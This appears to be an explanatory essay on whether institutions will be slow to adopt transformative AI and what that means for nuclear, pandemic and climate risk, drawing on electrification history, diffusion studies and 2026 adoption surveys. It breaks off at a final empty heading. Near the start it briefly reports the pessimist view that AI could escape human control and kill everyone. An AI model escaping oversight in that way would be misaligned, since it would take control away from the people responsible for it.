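# Slow adoption of transformative AI and the persistence of nuclear, pandemic and climate risk

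## Why might slow AI adoption leave older catastrophic risks in place?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Radical Optionality*, a policy argument on the website of the think tank LawAI, uses this definition and assumes that such AI could realistically arrive within ten years. This prospect has led some people who work on preventing global catastrophes to claim that nuclear war, pandemics and climate change now matter less, because AI will soon solve them or make them irrelevant.

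People give different reasons for thinking that transformative AI makes current work on older risks less valuable. Optimists expect AI to do what people want and to produce vaccines, cheap clean energy and ways out of military standoffs, so much of today's effort would duplicate work that machines will soon do better. Pessimists expect AI to escape human control and kill everyone, in which case preventing a pandemic in 2030 would change little. More mildly, *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World*, a post on a forum for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, recommends that workers in every field assume AI will reshape the world over the next 10 to 15 years and question any project that would not survive the change.

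A common reply grants that capable AI is coming. It turns on the gap between what AI can do and what institutions rely on it to do:

1. AI able to lower nuclear, pandemic and climate risk a great deal arrives.
2. To lower those risks, the institutions that manage them have to adopt it.
3. Adoption in those institutions takes decades.
4. Until then, the risks persist.
5. So for decades these risks remain largely in human hands.

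The argument already allows for fast technical progress, so a new AI breakthrough does not refute it. The claim that institutions must adopt the AI is easier to challenge, because a new organisation or a parallel system might achieve the same result without them (known as bypass). For example, a private sensor network could spot an outbreak before any health ministry did. The histories of electricity and computing offer evidence on whether adoption takes decades. Risks that persist can still rise or fall. AI could help an attacker build a pathogen before it helps a ministry stop one, and a treaty or vaccine could lower a risk without AI.

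The case for continuing to take older risks seriously is stronger against AI optimists than against AI pessimists. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 10 from AI and about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear weapons. Someone who accepts those estimates could reasonably put AI first. But they also imply about a 9 in 10 chance that AI causes no such catastrophe, and in that case the older hazards keep most of their importance.

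### From invention to reliance

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in an essay for the Knight Institute at Columbia University. They call AI a "normal technology", like electricity, and separate four stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads, sometimes with changes to laws, norms and the structure of organisations. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the sequence with software. Language models come first, followed by AI code editors. Individuals then start to build simple apps for themselves, and eventually people adapt to extremely personalised software.

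Integration delay is the number of years between AI being able to do a task and the responsible institution relying on it for that task. Reliance is a stricter test than use. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, cites a finding that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals deciding to adopt it. Individual doctors took it up very quickly, but this does not mean that a hospital, let alone a national health agency, will act on an AI's warning without a person's independent judgement.

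Hospitals have good reason to adopt AI cautiously. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during testing the model was in effect using the diagnosis it was supposed to make. Better auditing would catch that error sooner, but an institution that has experienced such a failure will still want a long trial of the next tool, even if it is far more capable.

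### Why people may still be in charge

Delay is only one reason why a risk might stay in human hands, and the reasons call for different remedies.

The institution may not have adopted AI yet because it lacks money, staff, secure computers, legal authority or evidence that the system works. In that case, human control is temporary, and faster procurement or testing would end it sooner.

Alternatively, the institution may have chosen to exclude AI. A government could decide that only its head of state may order a nuclear launch, however good the software becomes. More capable AI does not automatically weaken such a rule, and many people would regard the rule as a protection. Calling this "slow adoption" would wrongly imply that the government intends to hand over the decision but hasn't yet done so.

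Some physical outcomes are also beyond the control of both people and machines. Carbon dioxide already in the air will go on affecting the climate whoever sets energy policy, so "in human hands" describes this risk poorly. AI might still help people adapt, or one day remove the gas, but faster adoption cannot undo past emissions.

A rough way to tell these cases apart is to ask what would happen if the institution got a working AI system and full permission to use it tomorrow. If the risk would fall, the obstacle was delay; if the institution would decline to use the system, the obstacle is a choice; and if the risk would not change even with the system in use, the obstacle is physical. Real cases mix these obstacles. For example, a military may ban AI from launch decisions while it struggles for years to install AI that only checks its radar for faults.

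### The three hazards

Estimates of the probability of nuclear catastrophe are useless without a stated threshold, because the term covers events of very different sizes. A single detonation in a city would kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people. A large exchange between the United States and Russia, which together own close to nine tenths of the world's warheads, could kill hundreds of millions directly and many more through famine if smoke cooled the climate. Nine governments have nuclear weapons, and each relies on some form of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), meaning the sensors, links, command posts and procedures through which nuclear forces receive warnings and orders. Software could improve warning systems, but much of the danger comes from crises between states rather than faults in equipment, so diplomacy is also needed to settle the disputes that make a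 warning of attack believable.

A pandemic is usually considered catastrophic if it kills millions of people or more. COVID-19 met that threshold, with about seven million officially reported deaths and a true toll probably more than twice as large. An engineered pathogen could be worse than any natural one on record. Many organisations share responsibility for the response: laboratories detect the disease, health ministries decide on restrictions, companies develop and make vaccines, regulators approve them, and clinics give them to patients. AI could transform vaccine design without changing the other steps.

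Climate change has no single moment of catastrophe, so some analysts define catastrophe by a level of warming, such as 3°C above pre-industrial temperatures, and others by an event. A commenter on *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* suggested concentrating on disasters that could plausibly happen within a couple of decades, such as extreme weather on several continents at once or the collapse of the subpolar gyre, a circulating current in the North Atlantic. No one institution manages this risk. Energy ministries, utilities, grid operators, manufacturers and households each own some of the power stations, grids, factories, vehicles and buildings already in use, and they replace them slowly because most still work.

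### Risks that recur and risks of passing through

Annual risk is the probability that a given catastrophe happens in a particular year, if it has not happened before. Cumulative risk is the probability that it happens at least once over a stated period. If the annual risk is a constant *p*, the cumulative risk over *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For illustration only, an annual risk of 1% gives a cumulative risk of about 10% over ten years and 26% over thirty. The length of an integration delay therefore matters even when the risk in any single year is low.

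Some dangers grow with time and others don't, a distinction that EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent in it, as the chance of an asteroid strike does. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from moving into a new condition, and its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes. The entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. It also associates state risks with nature and step risks with human activity, but this is only a tendency. Nuclear arsenals, for example, are man-made but pose a state risk, because nuclear war could break out in any year that they exist.

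The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, worked out what this means for the speed of technological change. Their catastrophe is extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, a much higher threshold than most nuclear wars or pandemics would meet, though the arithmetic carries over. They write δ for the hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time. Add up δ over all future time and the result is an area, *X*. The chance of surviving throughout is e^(−*X*). (They use "cumulative risk" for *X* itself; the corresponding probability is 1 − e^(−*X*), which is nearly the same number when *X* is small.)

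Suppose first that the hazard depends only on the level of technology, *A*. Then *X* can also be added up level by level:

*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) ÷ (d*A*/d*t*) d*A*

The result depends entirely on the division by d*A*/d*t*, the speed of progress. A society that moves through a dangerous range of technology twice as fast accumulates half the risk from that range. In one worked example, with policy responding optimally and an initial hazard of 0.1% a year, a ten-year leap forward raises the chance of long-run survival by roughly 0.7 percentage points, from about 65%. Standing still for ever makes catastrophe certain, because the risk from a constant hazard keeps accumulating. In the abstract of a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that once any risky technology exists, the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and may be high.

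Faster AI shortens the period of exposure to the older dangers only if protections speed up too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which they don't. The hazard is *A* multiplied by *x*, where *A* is the level of technology and a lower *x* stands for better safety policies and tools. However fast technology advances, *x* falls on a fixed timetable, as (1 + *t*)⁻². If *A* grows as the square root of (1 + *t*), the area under the hazard curve, *X*, equals 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If *A* grows as (1 + *t*) to the power 1.5, *X* is infinite and survival is impossible. Institutions that improve at their own pace while technology advances much faster look much like the second case.

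For transition risk, the result depends on how danger responds to the speed of progress. In slides for an economics meeting, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) give two examples of this risk: a frontier virology laboratory and the building of an AI with unknown but immediate effects. They model the hazard as rising with the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. When ζ is 1, each new technology carries a fixed danger, like each trigger pull in Russian roulette, so faster progress leaves the total risk unchanged. When ζ is below 1, faster progress lowers the total risk. When ζ is above 1, simultaneous experiments are more dangerous than successive ones, so faster progress raises the total risk unless policy responds strongly enough to offset it.

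Nuclear war fits the recurring pattern best. Pandemics fit both patterns, since animal viruses reach people every year and a risky laboratory programme adds a separate danger. Climate change fits neither neatly, because ten more years of emissions raise the temperature for all the years that follow, as well as exposing the world to the same hazard for ten more years.

### Who expects slow adoption, and who does not

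Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic and social effects of AI to take decades, with adoption slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. They present this as the median outcome but give no probabilities. They say their reasoning would hold even if progress in AI methods became arbitrarily fast, because organisations would still have to learn, test and reorganise. They also expect people to keep control after AI has spread, with a growing share of human work spent specifying and supervising what AI does. In their 2026 Knight Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they recommend investment in resilience and concede that governments have so far been reluctant to pay for it.

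Someone can expect very capable AI soon and still doubt that it will change everything at once. On this intermediate view, the transition is a series of events spread unevenly over places and years. For example, good treatments for HIV exist, but cuts to American aid have taken them away from patients. The atomic bomb is also a poor precedent for forecasts of sudden transformation. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1951 that, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, the century would end in extinction, barbarism or a single world government. It ended with none of these, and conventional armies and diplomacy mattered throughout.

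The AI Futures Project thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor have studied the wrong adopters. In its view, the most aggressive users set the pace, and the ones that matter are AI laboratories, governments and militaries. Laboratories face little regulation and would use AI to build better AI, which could then help officials overcome the bureaucratic obstacles that slow everyone else. If that happened, the third premise would fail, because the length of the delay would depend on the technology that institutions were slow to adopt.

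The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei*, a 2026 interview with the chief executive of Anthropic, called diffusion an excuse for what models cannot yet do. He argued that firms hire people all the time, at great expense and knowing little about them, while an AI can read a company's files in minutes and a firm can copy one it has already vetted. Amodei took a middle position, saying that AI will spread much faster than any earlier technology but that legal review, security checks and staff training still take time. His evidence came largely from companies buying Anthropic's products, and a business that picks the wrong coding tool can cancel the subscription. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact*, predicted that strong AI would reach parts of the United States government last.

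Both camps' arguments are weakest on nuclear weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. The AI Futures Project names the military as a key adopter, citing $800 million of Defense Department contracts with AI companies, but admits that it does not know the details. Such contracts show that a military wants AI for some purpose, but they don't indicate when AI will enter nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), where a false alarm could start a war.

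## How long did earlier technologies take to spread?

The best-known evidence that adoption takes decades comes from the electrification of American factories. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that is used across the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, by the economic historian Paul David (2000), dates Thomas Edison's first central power stations to 1881. At the end of that decade, electric motors supplied well under 0.5% of the mechanical power in American manufacturing. Their share rose to about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904, and passed half only around 1920. Manufacturing productivity then surged, some forty years after Edison's first stations.

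### From steam engine to new factory

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine usually drove all the machines. Warren Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes metal shafts about three inches thick hanging from the ceiling and running the length of each floor. Belts and pulleys carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole system ran from morning to night, even when few machines were in use, and if a line shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped.

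Many factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in the 1890s, a single electric motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the usual shafts and belts. Other factories adopted group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one cluster of machines, so owners could shut down one workshop without stopping the others. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product, so the savings lowered total costs by less than 1% and gave owners little reason to scrap a working steam engine.

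The large gains came from unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. It usually cost somewhat more to install than group drive, partly because the motors needed five to seven times as much total capacity. But owners could arrange machines in the order of the work and move one without disturbing the rest. With no shafts overhead, cranes could travel anywhere in the building. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area.

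In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had risen by 20 or 30%, sometimes more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These were enthusiasts' own estimates, and owners disappointed by their conversions had less reason to report their results. But national statistics also show gains. In the figures Devine reproduces, manufacturing output per hour of work rose by about 12% between 1909 and 1919 and by about 72% in the following decade. Output per unit of capital, which had fallen for forty years, rose by about half.

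Engineers understood the advantages of unit drive long before most factories had it. By 1904 most observers expected it to become standard for nearly all large tools. Yet group drive still had vigorous defenders in 1926, and one shoe factory in Maine kept using an electric motor to turn its line shafts until 1962.

David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, argue that factories were slow to switch to electricity mainly because their buildings and machines, designed for steam, still worked, and replacing them early would have lost money. The prices that regional utilities charged for power also fell substantially only after about 1914 to 1917, helped by political changes that freed the utilities from most municipal regulation. In the 1920s, investment boomed and companies built new plants that they could design around electricity from the start.

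Electricity was only one cause of the surge. The First World War and the laws that followed it ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more selectively and keeping workers longer. David and Wright argue that these changes and electrification reinforced each other. They also suspect that the war delayed unit drive by disrupting investment. The boom, on the other hand, may have shortened the wait.

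Countries that started later moved faster. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. By 1930, Japan had switched to electric power more completely than the United States, although it depended entirely on borrowed technology. Small Japanese weaving firms went straight from hand looms to electric ones without owning a steam engine. Followers could copy a working design and avoid the pioneers' mistakes. A health ministry could learn from another country's AI system in the same way, but armed forces share much less about what has worked and failed.

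The forty-year figure also depends on when the count begins. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, count from the first usable product. For electricity, they take this to be the Niagara transmission line of 1896, and motors supplied half of factory power about 24 years later. If the count starts in 1904, when engineers already knew the case for unit drive, the middle of the productivity surge came about 20 years later. Integration delay starts when a technology can do the task, so the closest equivalent for electricity is nearer twenty years than forty. Likewise, integration delay has not yet begun for tasks that AI still cannot do, even though large language models have been invented.

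### Paying first and gaining later

Reorganisation costs money before it saves any. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson used this in a general explanation, called the productivity J-curve, of why productivity can seem to fall when a powerful technology arrives.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. It takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign procedures and train their colleagues. Output falls to 90 units while the wage bill stays the same, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The ten workers have produced valuable know-how, but official statistics mostly do not count it as output. Once they return to production, the redesigned firm makes 120 units, and measured productivity rises by a third from its low point. The statistics now overstate the improvement, because part of it is the return on an investment that they never recorded.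 On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting level, roughly in the shape of a J.

Computers seemed to fit this pattern. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replied that it was too early for the gains to show. He estimated that computers had spread about as far through the American economy by the late 1980s as electric power had through its factories at the start of the twentieth century. He also thought firms had taken the easy route, giving individuals personal computers to produce better-looking documents and reports without changing how groups worked together.

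Growth in American productivity picked up in the mid-1990s, as this account would predict, but slowed again about ten years later. Computing's effect was therefore delayed, as electricity's was, but the boom was much shorter than the era of high growth that David and Wright trace from the 1920s to the 1970s.

People can also use the J-curve to excuse failed investments. Productivity may dip both at a firm that is reorganising successfully and at one that is wasting its money, and nobody can tell which is which from productivity figures alone until the gain arrives or fails to. David warned that a transition can use up resources on approaches that fail, and that no market mechanism guarantees the gain.

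Institutions that manage catastrophic risk may find the dip especially hard to get through. A health ministry that runs its old and new outbreak-detection systems side by side has to pay for both from its annual budget, while a factory owner can borrow against future profits. The later gain is also harder to see than a factory's extra output. A better warning system may show no visible result for years because the disaster it guards against is rare.

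### The S-shaped curve

Researchers often describe the spread of a technology with an S-shaped curve. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches studied the share of corn land that American farmers planted with hybrid seed. In each state the share rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off, though the starting date and the speed of the rise varied between states. Griliches attributed much of this variation to profit, since farmers switched faster where hybrids paid better.

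The usual formula is the logistic curve, set out by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO). With the symbols simplified, it is:

*Y* = *K* ÷ (1 + e^(−(*a* + *bt*)))

Here *Y* is the share of potential users who have adopted the technology by time *t*. *K* is the share at which adoption levels off, *b* sets the speed, and *a* shifts the curve earlier or later. Adoption grows fastest when it reaches half of *K*, at *t* = −*a*/*b*. It takes about 4.4/*b* years to rise from 10% to 90% of *K*, which is ten years if *b* is 0.44 and forty if *b* is 0.11.

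Economists disagree about why adoption follows an S-curve. In epidemic models, people learn about a technology from those who already use it, so adoption spreads like an infection. Other models focus on differences between adopters. A large firm with skilled staff, for example, may profit from a machine years before a small one does. The explanation matters for efforts to speed up adoption. A successful public trial could persuade many hospitals that are unsure whether a system works, but it would do little for a hospital that cannot afford one.

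The formula also describes past adoption better than it predicts future adoption, because while *Y* is far below *K*, the curve is almost exactly exponential and very different ceilings fit the same early figures. Rapid early growth in AI use is therefore not enough to predict where adoption will level off.

A more basic problem is that the curve counts adopters and ignores how much each of them uses the technology. This hardly matters for hybrid corn, because a field either has the new seed or does not. But a country with a hundred telephones counts as an adopter just as much as one with a hundred million. Electricity use per person also has no obvious ceiling, since people keep finding new uses for it. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) assembled data on about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries. When they measured how much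 each technology was used after it arrived, the logistic pattern disappeared.

### Measuring the lag between countries

The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated lags from the shape of each country's usage over time, because old records rarely show when a country got its first tractor or telephone, and a single imported machine would mean little. Across 15 technologies and 166 countries, the average lag was 45 years, and newer technologies had spread faster than older ones.

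Their method relies on a regularity in the data. On a logarithmic scale, use of a technology rises steeply soon after it arrives and then flattens, and the curves for different countries look much alike apart from their position. A late arrival shifts the curve to the right, while low intensity of use shifts it down. Leaving out adjustments for national income, the equation is:

log *u* = *m* + *gt* + *c* ln(*t* − *τ* − *D*)

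Here *u* is the amount of use, *τ* is the year of invention and *D* is the adoption lag, so the last bracket is the number of years since the technology arrived. The level *m* differs between countries, while *g* and *c* are the same in every country for a given technology.

The telephone, invented in 1876, illustrates how this separates late arrival from low use. Suppose it reached one country in 1886 and another in 1906. By 1916 the bracket equals 30 for the early adopter and 10 for the late one, so the last term adds *c*/30 a year to growth in the early country and *c*/10 in the late one, where the boost is also fading faster. Researchers can therefore estimate when the technology arrived from how sharply a country's curve is bending, even if the data begin some years after that. Any gap that remains once the bend has faded reflects how intensively each country uses the technology.

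*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) estimates how long 25 technologies took to reach 139 countries and how intensively each country used them. On average, a technology arrived 42 years after its invention, and non-Western countries used technologies about 47% as intensively as Western ones. Over two centuries, poor countries narrowed the gap in arrival times but fell further behind in use, so for most of the twentieth century, getting a technology was less of an obstacle than using it widely. In the paper's model, the changes in arrival times and use explain about three quarters of the growth in the income gap between 1820 and 2000.

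The accuracy of these lags depends on the assumed shape of the curve, and Comin and Mestieri acknowledge that some unmeasured influence on use could distort them. As a check, they let the curve's bend vary from country to country, and the new lags had a correlation of 0.93 with the originals. The method therefore seems fairly robust, though a lag of 42 years is still a model estimate rather than a direct observation.

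Fink and colleagues extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding mobile networks, solar power, wind power and electric cars. They estimate that the average lag is 41 years and that developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones. The lags vary enormously, as a selection of their estimates shows.

| Technology | Year the count starts | Mean lag (years) | Countries with usable estimates |
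|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 | 38 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 49 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 73 |
| Kidney transplant | 1954 | 14 | 24 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 35 |
| Personal computer | 1973 | 14 | 63 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 43 |
| 4G mobile network | 2009 | 2 | 32 |

Considered separately, differences between technologies account for about 58% of the variation in adoption lags, and differences between countries for about 28%. An overall average is therefore a poor guide to AI unless we know which of these technologies AI resembles. AI software that runs on existing computers looks more like the internet, but an AI system that needs new power lines or laboratories may spread more like solar power.

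### Is adoption getting faster?

Fink and colleagues report that lags fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The decline is convincing, but the 15-year figure does not match their detailed results. Only two of the 31 technologies, 3G and 4G, date from after 2000, and their mean lags are 7 and 2 years. Averaging the country estimates for everything invented since 1950 gives about 16.5 years, so the reported fall probably compares technologies invented before 1950 with all those invented since.

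Part of the acceleration comes from the choice of starting dates. The count for solar power begins with a silicon cell at Bell Labs in 1954, decades before panels were cheap enough for most uses, and the count for electric cars begins with a General Motors prototype in 1973. The count for 3G and 4G begins when a company first offered the service to the public, after years of development. The lags for mobile networks would be longer if they were also counted from the laboratory, and counting every technology from its first commercial sale would shorten some of the other lags.

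The outcome measures differ too. For electricity and solar power, the researchers use the amount generated. For 2G, 3G and 4G, they use the number of people a network covers, whether or not those people own a phone. By this measure, developing economies use 4G 35% more intensively than advanced economies, but the figure reflects where the masts are more than how people use them.

Even so, personal computers, the internet and organ transplants arrived much sooner after their invention than ships, railways or the telegraph had. Across all the technologies, the typical lag is about 1.1% shorter for each later year of invention. For inventions after 1990 the rate is 5.7%, but that estimate is based only on three generations of mobile network.

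Extending the long-run trend to a technology invented in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, gives a typical adoption lag of about 8 years. Extending the trend separately for each group of countries gives about 10 years for advanced economies and 8 for developing ones. Advanced economies have usually had the shorter lags, so this reversal is a good reason not to treat the trend as a forecast.

### From countries to institutions

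All these averages describe technologies that succeeded, because Fink and colleagues, like Comin and Mestieri before them, chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. Supersonic airliners and nuclear-powered merchant ships worked, but they are not included. The averages therefore don't measure how often a promising technology stalls, and they probably make adoption look more certain than it is. The researchers also kept only estimates that were plausible and statistically precise, which left 57% of the country-technology pairs.

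An opposite bias makes the average lag overstate the delay for the countries that matter most to nuclear risk. The average counts every country equally, and only 17 of the 139 in the WIPO sample are advanced economies. Electricity took 49 years to arrive on average but reached the fastest tenth of countries within about 19 years. The United States and China, which develop the most capable AI, may have practically no adoption lag. A long average lag is therefore more useful for estimating when an outbreak-detection system might reach a poor country than when AI might reach the Pentagon.

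A technology can also arrive in a country long before people there rely on it. Electricity reached the United States almost as soon as Edison could sell it, an adoption lag of close to zero, but American factories took about forty years to reorganise around it. The global average adoption lag of 41 years is the time from invention to arrival in a typical country, so neither figure is evidence for the other. Many countries went through both delays, one after the other.

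Even the factory evidence is only an indirect guide to how quickly a ministry or an army would adopt AI. Factories that kept their line shafts too long faced competitors with lower costs, and newcomers could build better plants. A health ministry has no such rival at home, so it lacks that pressure. Foreign rivals may push an army to adopt AI faster than a ministry would, but an army seldom gets to test its choices in a major war. If factories eventually changed because of competition, public institutions could take longer than the history of factory electrification suggests.

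## How fast is AI being adopted now?

In August 2026, about 61% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. But workers used it for only about 5% of their working hours. Both figures come from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*.

People use "adoption" for at least four quantities: how many people have tried AI, how many hours of work they do with it, how many firms use it in production, and how many institutions depend on it for consequential decisions. The future of nuclear, pandemic and climate risk depends mostly on the last of these, which has the worst data.

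### People and hours

The tracker's figures come from the Real-Time Population Survey, which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run online every quarter with about 5,000 working-age adults. Respondents answer questions such as "Do you use Generative AI?" Someone who tried a chatbot once and gave up will probably answer no, so the share who have ever tried AI must be higher than the survey's figure. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming 2026) shows a rise from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. The August figure is 60.8%.

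Use at work has been less steady. In a companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, the share of employed adults who use generative AI for their job rose from 33.3% to 45.2% over the same period, then fell to 40.5% in August. The survey reaches about 3,500 workers a quarter, so chance would seldom move the figure by more than two or three points. The fall could reflect a real decline in use or a change in who answered. It has lasted only one quarter, and the figure also dipped in late 2024 before rising six times in a row.

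The share of working hours in which people used AI grew from 4.1% in 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to 5.3% in August, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. The August figure works out to about 13% of each user's working time on average, or roughly five hours in a 40-hour week. Workers estimate that AI saves 2.1% of all working hours, or about 50 minutes a week per worker, including non-users.

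People who answer online surveys for money may be unusually comfortable with new software. However, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates of ChatGPT use that closely match those from a survey that recruited people by postal address and included some without internet access. The wording of the question probably matters more than how people are recruited. Gallup surveyed 23,717 employees in February 2026 and found that half used AI at work (Tom's Hardware, *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*), but this includes people who used it only occasionally over a year. Only 28% used it every day or a few times a week.

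Bick and colleagues also measured AI use by task. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks in that worker's occupation, and asked which ones the worker did and which ones AI helped with. In two fifths of tasks, more than 20% of the people who do the task use AI for it, but the share doesn't exceed 70% in any task. The researchers call this pattern "widespread but shallow". People doing nearly identical work differ a great deal in whether they use AI. Those who use it for one task tend to use it for others, so shallow use may deepen once people have made the effort to learn it.

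### Firms

The US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, drawn in rotation from a pool of 1.2 million. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), traces the changes in the survey's wording, which make the trend hard to follow. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in "producing goods or services" during the previous two weeks. Esposito and Zhang report that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 10% in October 2025. The Bureau then broadened the question to "any of its business functions", and the figure jumped to 17%. The latest figure for AI use in producing goods or services is therefore more than a year old.

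Under the broader question, AI use reached 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. A presidential order then required the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The share in the two weeks to 1 November was 25.0%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's regularly updated copy of the data. The new term doesn't seem to have changed the answers much.

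These percentages give every firm equal weight, regardless of size. Among firms with at least 250 employees, about 41% used AI by early October. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but those firms accounted for 32% of employment. Around the same time, 41 to 43% of workers told Bick and colleagues that they used AI for their jobs. The two surveys cover somewhat different groups of workers, but the gap suggests that many people use AI at firms that do not report using it. Bonney and colleagues also conclude that workers can adopt AI even if their firm has not, and that a firm can adopt it even if most of its workers have not.

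*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, in which 69% of firms actively used AI. This is much higher than the Census figure, probably in part because of the size of the firms. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Either these firms are in the early part of the J-curve or AI has so far done little for them.

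### Is AI spreading faster than computers did?

Generative AI reached about 44% of American workers in a third of the time that personal computers took, according to the Harvard University tracker. The ratio depends on the starting dates chosen. The IBM PC went on sale in 1981, and twelve years later 46% of workers used a computer at work. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and generative AI reached 45% of workers about three and a half years later.

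Esposito and Zhang instead measure each technology's adoption from its first usable product. For AI, they take this to be GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The table shows the share of American workers who used each technology at work.

| Technology | Clock starts | Share of workers using it at work |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 1977 | 25% after 7 years, 37% after 12, 46% after 16, 56% after 26 |
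| Internet | 1995 | 16% after 2 years, 26% after 5, 42% after 6 |
| Generative AI | 2019 | 33% after 5 years, 45% after 7 |

Counting from GPT-2, AI has still spread about twice as fast as the computer, but no faster than the internet. This starting point probably makes AI adoption look slower than it is, because hardly anyone used GPT-2 at work, while people bought the computers of 1977 to use them.

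In their Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor object to comparing AI adoption with PC adoption in this way, because the comparison leaves out cost and intensity of use. A personal computer was expensive, and a firm that bought one meant to use it, whereas anyone can open a chatbot for free. They cite an early result from the same survey team, which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this came to only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. They argue that, depending on the measure, AI may have spread much more slowly than the PC did.

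The newest figure for hours, 5.3%, is above the top of that range but still small, so the objection about intensity holds up. It would be stronger with figures for how many hours people spent at computers in the 1980s, which neither side of the comparison supplies. Low cost supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less clearly. It makes a user count weaker evidence of commitment, but it is also a reason to expect AI to spread faster than machines that firms had to buy, install and replace.

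### Which sectors use it

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of all businesses were using AI in early May. The share was highest in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, at 39.7%. It was 33.9% in finance and insurance and about 14% in retail.

In the survey to 1 November, 25.3% of health and social care businesses used AI, slightly above the national figure despite the sector's reputation for lagging. Nursing homes used it at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services. The survey counts a clinic as a user even if it only drafted one leaflet with AI in the previous two weeks, so the figure doesn't measure use in diagnosis or treatment.

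Bick and colleagues report that people use AI least for tasks involving manual work or direct contact with people and equipment. They suggest that responsibility for mistakes may discourage use in care and safety jobs, which include some of these tasks. Office clerks also use AI less than researchers had predicted from the content of their work, perhaps because of privacy and compliance rules. Jobs with more use than predicted tend to give workers a lot of freedom over how they work, much more than a soldier or a control-room operator usually has.

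### Why consequential uses may lag

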